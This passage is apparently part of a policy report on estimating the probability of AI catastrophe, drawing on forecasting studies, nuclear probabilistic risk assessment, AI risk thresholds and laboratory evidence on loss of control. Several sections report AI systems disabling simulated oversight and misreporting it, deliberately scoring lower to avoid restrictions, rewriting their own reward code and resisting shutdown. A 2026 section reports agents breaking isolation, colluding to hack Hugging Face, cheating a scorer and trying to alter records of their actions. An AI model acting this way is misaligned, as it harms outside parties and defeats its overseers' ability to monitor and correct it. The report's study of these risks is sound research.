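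They answer that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a serious objection to banning open AI models based on a survey, but a weaker objection to funding safety research, which restricts nobody. People who would be killed in a catastrophe could likewise ask AI developers to justify the belief that the risk is small enough to impose on everyone else.

Forecasting can be useful even when the estimate is unreliable. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a former employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, cites the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear war to predicting a modern American election using only results from before 1804. Acton still recommended making such forecasts, because doing so makes forecasters ask which events would raise or lower the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of nearer,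 more measurable outcomes, such as AI's effect on jobs.

### Where the disagreement comes from

After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study to find out why people disagreed. It brought together forecasters who were sceptical of AI risk and others who were concerned about it, and asked them to identify events in the next few years that would change their minds. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the groups began about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and barely moved. They expected that learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would narrow the gap by only about one point.

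The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low wellbeing or extinction. Many of the sceptics evidently accept that AI could do immense harm, and differ from the concerned group mainly over how soon and in what form. They consider extinction by 2100 very unlikely, but a minister should not take this to mean that they think AI is safe.

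Some of the disagreement has little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that people's estimates depend on how fragile they think the world is, as well as on what they know about the technology.

Forecasters may also make different assumptions about what people will do. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect it. Forecasters can't set prevention aside in the same way for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of the work of building them. A forecaster might give a low probability because they expect governments to impose strict controls. If ministers then cited that forecast as a reason not to impose the controls, the forecast would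 rest on a false assumption.

Surveying more people would measure these differences more precisely, but it would not reveal the true probability if most respondents shared the same bias. Growing agreement among forecasters might also be weak evidence of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future forecasters, knowing that the tournament's experts said 3% and its superforecasters 0.38%, to start from those figures and adjust them only slightly.

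## How nuclear engineers estimate rare accidents, and attempts to do so for AI

Engineers can estimate the chance of a disaster by working out how it would happen and calculating the probability of each step, rather than by asking people how likely it is. Nuclear regulators have used this approach for decades, and some researchers want to apply it to AI. The best-known nuclear example, however, concerned a bomb rather than a reactor, and the probability that people quote from it may never have been calculated.

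### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe recalled doing the calculation and finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

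Three physicists set out a fuller argument in a secret Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. They compared the energy that nitrogen fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Where they did not know a quantity, they assumed a value that favored the reaction, and the losses were still larger. But they wanted further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

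The report gave no probability of ignition. The famous figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

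Bethe later said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was impossible rather than improbable. He had sounded less certain soon after the war, when he called public concern about a chain reaction in the air or sea "very well taken" (Bethe, 1946) and told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, while Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give 3 in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. The larger figure is 90 times the smaller, and neither comes with a calculation.

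The physicists could use well-understood physics to rule out ignition. No law of physics prevents a reactor from melting down, so engineers have to estimate how often meltdowns will happen.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the chance of a rare accident by combining the chances of the failures that lead to it. Engineers can't watch a reactor for 100,000 years to count accidents, but power stations have thousands of pumps and valves, and engineers can use maintenance records to work out how often these fail.

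The calculation starts with an initiating event, such as a storm that cuts a power station off from the grid. Engineers then draw an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every ten years on average, and its main cooling system then fails one time in 100. When the main cooling fails, the backup fails one time in 100. If both fail, the reactor core overheats, and the containment building around it lets radioactive material escape one time in ten.

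| What happens after the power loss | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main cooling works | 0.1 × 0.99 | About 1 in 10 |
| Main cooling fails, backup works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Both fail, containment holds | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 9 in a million |
| Both fail, containment leaks | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in a million |

The last two rows both involve damage to the core, so the annual chance of core damage is 1 in 100,000. In a full assessment, engineers repeat this calculation for every initiating event they can identify and add up the results.

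To find the chance of failure at each branch, engineers draw a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The backup cooling might fail because a pump does not start (0.5%), because a valve sticks (0.4%) or because both emergency generators break down. If each generator fails 3% of the time, both fail 0.09% of the time. Any one of these three problems would stop the cooling, so engineers add their chances to get a total chance of failure of about 1%.

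These calculations assume that the failures are independent. Suppose instead that the equipment for both cooling systems is in the same basement, and that one in 1,000 of the storms that cut the power also floods the basement. Flooding alone then causes core damage with a probability of 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000 per year, which is ten times the risk from all the separate failures in the table. A third cooling system in the same basement would greatly reduce the risk from separate failures, but would not reduce the risk from flooding.

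Engineers can still multiply the probabilities if they allow for the flood and put the chance that the backup fails after the main cooling has failed at about 1 in 10, not 1 in 100. The difficulty is anticipating events like the flood. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that burned the cables of several safety systems at once.

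### The Reactor Safety Study and the safety goals

Seven months after that fire, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined two American power stations and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to the study's summary, 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to cause an accident that killed 1,000 people.

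After critics attacked the study, the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The Lewis review, published in 1978, supported the method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Data on many failures were poor, and the team had no adequate way to account for failures with a common cause. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

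Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misunderstood the problem and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk, while regulators concentrated on the sudden rupture of large pipes. The study was therefore more useful for identifying possible accidents than for estimating their frequency. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that investigators of the accident recommended wider use of PRA. In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using it throughout its regulation.

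In 1986, the commission set safety goals that defined acceptable risk. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, with a similar limit for cancer. The commission also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years. In practice, engineers usually use a benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, because they can calculate the chance of core damage without predicting how radiation would spread and whom it would harm.

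The reactor in the example easily meets the core-damage benchmark without the flood but narrowly misses it when the flood is included. The benchmark is less strict than it may sound. If each of about 400 reactors worldwide had a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of core damage, the world could expect such an event about once every 25 years.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

By March 2011, when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Three major accidents had damaged reactor cores, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. That is one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, about twice the benchmark rate and four times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five, or one per 2,900 reactor-years.

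Three accidents are too few to establish the accident rate precisely, though critics of the nuclear industry take this record as proof that its calculations are too optimistic. At the benchmark rate, one would expect 1.45 accidents in 14,500 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 18%. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate looks worse, because at that rate the chance would be under 4%.

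Defenders also object to applying an American figure to the whole world. Chernobyl's Soviet reactor became unstable at low power and lacked a Western-style containment building, and Rasmussen's team never claimed to assess it. Defenders add that the industry made changes after each accident, so the historical rate overstates the present risk. Reactors have run for roughly 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without another meltdown. This is weak evidence of improvement, because even at the old rate there would be a 29% chance of no meltdowns over that period.

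Fukushima is harder to dismiss. The earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. One generator that survived kept two neighbouring reactors cool. The three meltdowns were not independent, so counting them separately exaggerates the statistical evidence. But they show how a single cause can disable several safety systems at several reactors. A risk assessment that leaves out a tsunami of that height can be wrong even if all its other calculations are correct.

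### Risk thresholds for AI

A risk threshold is a stated level of probability or severity above which people do not accept an activity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from several industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

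When Koessler and colleagues were writing, AI companies did not appear to have limits of this kind. Some had capability thresholds instead, which require extra precautions once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A capability is easier to test than a risk, but a list of capabilities does not show how much risk the company is accepting. Koessler and colleagues suggested that companies first choose an acceptable level of risk, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level and which precautions would bring it back down.

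Suppose a company decides that its model must not raise the annual chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. It believes that 20 groups attempt an attack each year, and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. The model would reach the limit if it raised each group's chance to 1.5 in 100,000. No experiment with volunteers could detect such a small change. The company would have to estimate the change from tests of separate steps, and its estimate of the total added risk would still depend on its guess that 20 groups would try.

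Koessler and colleagues saw this difficulty as the main argument against relying on risk thresholds. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. But a company that sets its limit in advance cannot decide that the risk is acceptable after seeing the results. They concluded that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI without determining them, at least until estimates improve, and that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds.

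### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues, including the physicist Max Tegmark, named the probability of losing control of superintelligent AI the "Compton constant". They wanted companies to calculate it, as Compton had supposedly calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere. As a first step, they had language models play four games in which a weaker model tried to catch or restrain a stronger one. When the stronger model was rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale, the estimated chance of successful oversight ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape attempt to 51.7% in a debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

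Tegmark has put the Compton constant at 90%, according to PC Gamer, and argued that it is not enough for companies to "feel good about" their chances. Results from the games cannot be used to estimate a real-world figure, because researchers told the models to deceive their overseers in settings much simpler than an AI company, and an AI system that describes an escape plan in a game may be unable to carry it out.

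The paper makes a more useful point about repetition. If *p* is the chance of losing control each time a company relies on this kind of oversight, and τ is the time between those occasions, the time until there is a 50% chance of having lost control is:

t = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

If *p* is 1% and a company takes the risk every month, *t* is 69 months, or less than six years. If *p* is 0.1%, *t* is about 58 years. The company can therefore reduce the danger by taking the risk less often as well as by making each attempt safer. The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is doubtful if the company uses the same flawed method every time.

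### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Researchers have made more progress with crime, because cyberattacks happen often and their costs are partly known. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each, they calculated the expected annual damage by multiplying four factors:

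attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 groups each made 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeeded, and each success caused $200,000 of damage, the total would be $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 50%, the total would rise fivefold, to about $101 million. Errors multiply too, so experts who moderately overestimate all four factors will greatly overestimate the total.

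Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then gaining access to more of it. They estimated the chance that each step would succeed if the previous one had, much as engineers do in an event tree. They first estimated the damage without AI, using published reports and case studies. Then they asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks. Finally, they used a computer to draw many random values from the experts' ranges and estimate a range for the total damage.

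Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. They assessed just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

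When human experts and the AI model both assessed the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times larger. The eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts may therefore understate the danger.

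In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two they lowered it, partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable tools would hinder the attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for attacks without AI, which excluded some of the most damaging possibilities. This could lower the average even if AI made no difference. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

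The NRC uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power stations, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out, so relying on it does not in itself make AI risk models unscientific. But reactor experts can draw on decades of records, whereas no data connect a score on a hacking benchmark to the number of businesses that criminals will attack.

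### A ceiling on accidental nuclear launch

Saltini and Pan propose a numerical limit on the risk from using AI in the systems that detect attacks and transmit orders for nuclear weapons. China and the United States affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use these weapons, but Saltini and Pan consider this inadequate because a person in charge may trust a faulty AI system. They suggest that states agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below a fixed level, such as 1 in 10 million per year, and let each state decide how to do so. They compare this to a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whatever device opens it.

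Their example of an event tree begins with an AI system reporting a threat that does not exist. Other systems might correct the error, or an operator might check the original data. If both safeguards fail, the false report could lead to a recommendation to strike. Suppose the AI system makes such an error once every ten years, and each safeguard fails one time in 1,000. The annual risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 10 million, which is equal to the limit. But if operators have learned to trust reports that pass the automatic checks, they might accept one in ten of the false ones. The risk is then 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the limit, even though a human still makes the decision.

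No one could tell from experience whether a state was meeting the limit. About 80 years have passed without an accidental nuclear launch, but there would be a 5% chance of that even if the annual risk were nearly 4%. States would have to trust the calculation, and would probably refuse to show one another the details of their command systems. The limit would also apply to each state separately, so if all nine nuclear-armed states just met it, the combined annual risk would be about 1 in 1.1 million.

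Saltini and Pan acknowledge that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may not be able to calculate the risk with confidence. They think trying to calculate it would still be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control does not guarantee safety.

### What engineers know about reactors but not about AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why methods from nuclear engineering do not transfer easily to AI. Traditional probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) assumes that engineers can identify most of the ways a system might fail. This is harder for general-purpose AI systems, which carry out many tasks in unpredictable settings and may give wrong answers that look correct. Murray and colleagues likewise say that their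 method cannot cover entirely new kinds of attack.

There is also little data on failures. Criminals do not publish their unsuccessful attacks, victims often keep quiet, and records of software vulnerabilities seldom mention whether attackers used AI. As AI use spreads, researchers will find it harder to know what would have happened without it. Tests measure what a system can do, but not how often someone will use it to cause harm. Some systems can also detect when researchers are testing them, so their behaviour in a test may be misleading.

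Most existing risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. An AI system that writes more convincing phishing emails may also write better malicious code, making several steps of an attack easier at once. Safeguards can also fail together. If a company uses one copy of an AI model to monitor another, both may miss the same problem, just as a flood can disable two generators in the same basement.

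A reactor's design changes little over decades, so engineers can learn from its past failures. AI companies replace their models within months, so evidence about one model may not apply to the next. People also adapt to AI safeguards, which pumps and valves cannot do. For example, if a bank blocks one kind of attack, criminals can try another.

All of these problems are worse for permanent loss of control, because researchers have no past cases to count, as they do for cyberattacks.

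### What the calculations can still do

Few defenders of these models claim they already produce reliable probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent compared with established practice in other dangerous industries. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it forces people to state their assumptions and shows where evidence is missing. They also describe a version of PRA for AI that places risks in broad bands instead of assigning each an exact probability.

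A model can also show which precaution would help most. If attackers usually fail because they cannot move through a victim's network, an AI system that helps with that step is more dangerous than one that helps with a step they already find easy. A company could test for that ability and strengthen its defences there. Murray and colleagues add that when two experts disagree about the total risk, a detailed model can show whether they differ over the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage. The surveys of extinction risk could not show this, because respondents were asked for only a single number.

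The Reactor Safety Study supports this more modest case, because it drew attention to small leaks and operator errors even though its estimate of the overall probability was unreliable. But regulators had a growing record of equipment failures and minor accidents that they could use to improve later assessments. AI developers would need to report their own failures and near misses for AI risk assessments to improve in the same way.

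Others want governments to plan without estimating probabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes risks with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 per year, as well as emerging risks more than two years away. It proposes choosing a wide range of possible crises and asking what the government would need to be able to do in each. If an AI system copied itself onto rented computers, for example, someone would have to detect it, and an agency would need the legal power to shut the computers down.

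Mengesha and colleagues ran a trial assessment of 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested, including one that counted only the worst cases and one that favoured measures useful in many crises. No more than two people rated each capability, so the trial was too small to establish the ranking. If a larger exercise confirmed it, ministers who disagreed about the probability of a catastrophe could still agree on what to prepare first, though not on how much to spend.

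## What tests and incidents show about the probability

No AI system has yet escaped human control and killed people on a large scale. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because frontier AI has a short history and changes quickly. Researchers have also tested how AI systems behave in the laboratory, and in 2026 they could study real incidents in which AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) did things their operators had not intended.

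### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a technology has the same chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe every year, and *n* years pass without one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely, so the highest value they cannot reject is the one for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*^(−*np*). Taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3, so the upper limit on the annual risk is about 3/*n*.

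| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual risk that fits the record |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Roughly four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. (The 53% figure comes from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is too rough for such a short record.) The true risk could be far lower, or zero, but four years without a catastrophe cannot show that. They also barely help distinguish between smaller risks. Someone who began with equal confidence in an annual risk of 1% and one of 0.01% would now be 51% confident in the lower one.

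Engineers can gather evidence faster by counting system-years, as they count reactor-years. A company that ran 30,000 copies of an AI system for a year without a catastrophe could say that the risk was probably below 1 in 10,000 per copy per year. But if each copy carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, the company could expect about three catastrophes a year. To show that all the copies together had an annual risk below 1 in 10,000, it would still need 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The copies also share any flaw in the model and might all fail in response to the same event, so they are not independent trials.

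### Changing systems that can recognise tests

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, but AI companies replace their models within months. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate it grows elevenfold in two years, so a clean record from a two-year-old system is weak evidence about its successor.

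Thorough testing before release is less informative if a system behaves differently in tests than in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. A model may consider this without changing its behaviour. In the worst case, however, it would always behave well when it suspected a test. If it passed 1,000 tests, only 40 would then be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use,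 and the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 7% instead of 0.3%.

Outsiders also have limited access to the results. Companies design most safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors check.

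### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is worse for rare catastrophes than for common harms such as fraud. Statisticians can measure fraud while it is still small, but they could not measure how often catastrophes happen until several had occurred, which would be far too late.

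Bengio and colleagues found that experts disagreed about loss of control. Some considered human extinction plausible, while others thought AI would never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. They identified three conditions for a severe loss of control: AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to do so, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot, for example, has fewer opportunities than an agent that can rent computers.

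Researchers had seen early signs of the first two conditions in the laboratory. When they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. But agents still lost track of long tasks, and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control, but found too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would become more dangerous.

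Their evidence stops before December 2025. By July 2026, the UN panel had reported that the length of certain software tasks agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel expected that, if this pace continued, agents would soon finish work that takes human programmers days or weeks. This weakens the argument that agents cannot work independently for long enough to be dangerous.

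The panel's preliminary report is more alarming than the safety report. The panel wrote that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence of violations was accumulating. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It still called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and recommended tests in more realistic settings and continued monitoring after release.

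Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in a statement that the United Nations (2026) published with the report that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". This goes further than the panel's sentence about guarantees, which concerns agents that break instructions, something they can do without hurting anyone.

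Neither statement implies a particular probability. The two reports also do not independently confirm each other, since Bengio also chaired the safety report. The panel's support is still broad. Its members come from every region, including the United States, China and Russia, and they affirmed that they generally agree with the findings, though not with every point.

### How good the laboratory evidence is

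Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined the quality of the experiments behind these warnings. They identified eight properties that would make losing control of AI more likely, based on published accounts of how it might happen. They then chose 19 influential studies of those properties, which gave 25 findings to assess because some studies covered more than one property.

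Three of the researchers scored every finding separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. They asked whether the experiment measured the property it claimed to measure (construct validity), whether it covered all the property's important aspects (content validity), and whether the result would hold outside the experiment (external validity). For each kind, they rated the finding as reasonable, needing caution, or insufficient.

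A single "insufficient" score made a finding "speculative". A finding with at least two "reasonable" scores counted as strong and made the property "highly plausible" or, if the result was negative, "highly implausible". Findings that mostly needed caution made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". Uuk and colleagues then combined the findings on each property and checked how the verdicts would change under stricter or more generous scoring.

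| Property | Findings for | Findings against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
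| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score it) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing its own circumstances) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
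| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Twenty of the 25 findings supported the property being studied, but none of the 20 was strong. The only strong finding was evidence against situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues called the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible".

The most widespread weakness was external validity, or whether results hold outside the test, and no finding received a "reasonable" score for it. Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed 16 models in staged crises where they faced shutdown. Some acted in ways that would preserve them, but the scenario made a harmful act the only way for a model to protect its goal. The models may have been solving the problem the scenario posed rather than trying to survive.

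Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, though nobody had trained them to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate it. Few developers would deliberately train a model this way, so the result shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would arise in practice.

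Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the evidence for loss of control. They stress that the term is not a probability and does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. Researchers can have excellent evidence of a one-in-a-million danger and poor evidence of a likely one. Uuk and colleagues also did not combine the eight properties into an overall judgement of risk, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact.

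They also warn that the verdicts may already be out of date, because the studies covered systems available up to mid-2025. That seems likely for situational awareness, given AISI's results with Claude Mythos 5.2.

The choice of studies could have biased the conclusion towards danger, since striking demonstrations attract more attention than experiments that find nothing. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that even this selection produced only weak support. Three of the six researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

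Better experiments may not be possible for the most dangerous abilities. For example, a responsible researcher would not let an AI system escape onto the internet to find out whether it can survive there.

### Degrees of loss of control

People who discuss real incidents need to separate minor failures from disasters, or they risk "crying wolf", as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) put it. Stix and colleagues reviewed the scenarios in earlier research and proposed three degrees of loss of control, based on how much harm an event causes and how hard it is to stop.

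| Degree | Harm | Chance of regaining control |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold for a national-level event in US risk assessments | Relatively easy |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe possible, such as human extinction | None |

Stix and colleagues intended the boundaries as rough guides. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, so they would not count a deviation as loss of control. Two officials using different definitions could therefore agree on the facts of an incident but disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

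### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know about the break-in at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI later let investigators from two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They worked together on ways to cheat, and joined the attack mainly to learn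 how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions.

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, wrote in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer. He also noted that the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the breach went. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read the material, and let the company remove confidential information. They said the removals did not affect their conclusions.

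From what the investigators published, the incident looks like a deviation. They described no damage on a national scale, and activity on the agents' main message board had dropped sharply by 13 July. But regaining control may not have been easy, because the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after that date.

Other organisations have had similar problems. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring. It resumed most testing by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

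### Near misses or contained failures

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and suggested it might be the last one people get. On this view, the incidents are near misses. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science reasoned that several things would need to go wrong together before AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Several things did go wrong together in July 2026, when the barriers between agents failed, hundreds of agents joined forces against an outside company, and the people in charge did not notice. These failures were not independent, because the agents could organise the attack only after they had found a way to communicate.

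The incidents can also be read as contained failures that are little evidence about catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR found no sign that they were seeking lasting power. Researchers had asked them to hack and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks, so similar behaviour is probably rarer in ordinary use. The safeguards also sometimes worked. In another AISI test with an impossible task, a model tried to reach the institute's own systems from outside and set off a security alert. It did no damage, and no information leaked.

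Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why both readings are reasonable. The expected number of catastrophes a year is:

serious incidents per year × chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe

If there are 20 serious incidents a year and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 2%. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the annual risk is about 1 in 500,000. The events of 2026 provide evidence about how often serious incidents happen, but hardly any about the chance that one becomes a catastrophe. Even if all 20 incidents ended harmlessly, the 95% upper confidence limit on that chance would be about 14%.

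How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk therefore depends on why they thought it was low. People who expected agents to follow instructions, or expected operators to notice quickly when agents did not, should raise their estimates. People who already expected agents to break rules, but thought they could not survive a determined shutdown or cause mass death, have less reason to do so. It is no longer credible that AI agents are unlikely to act against their operators' wishes, though they may still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

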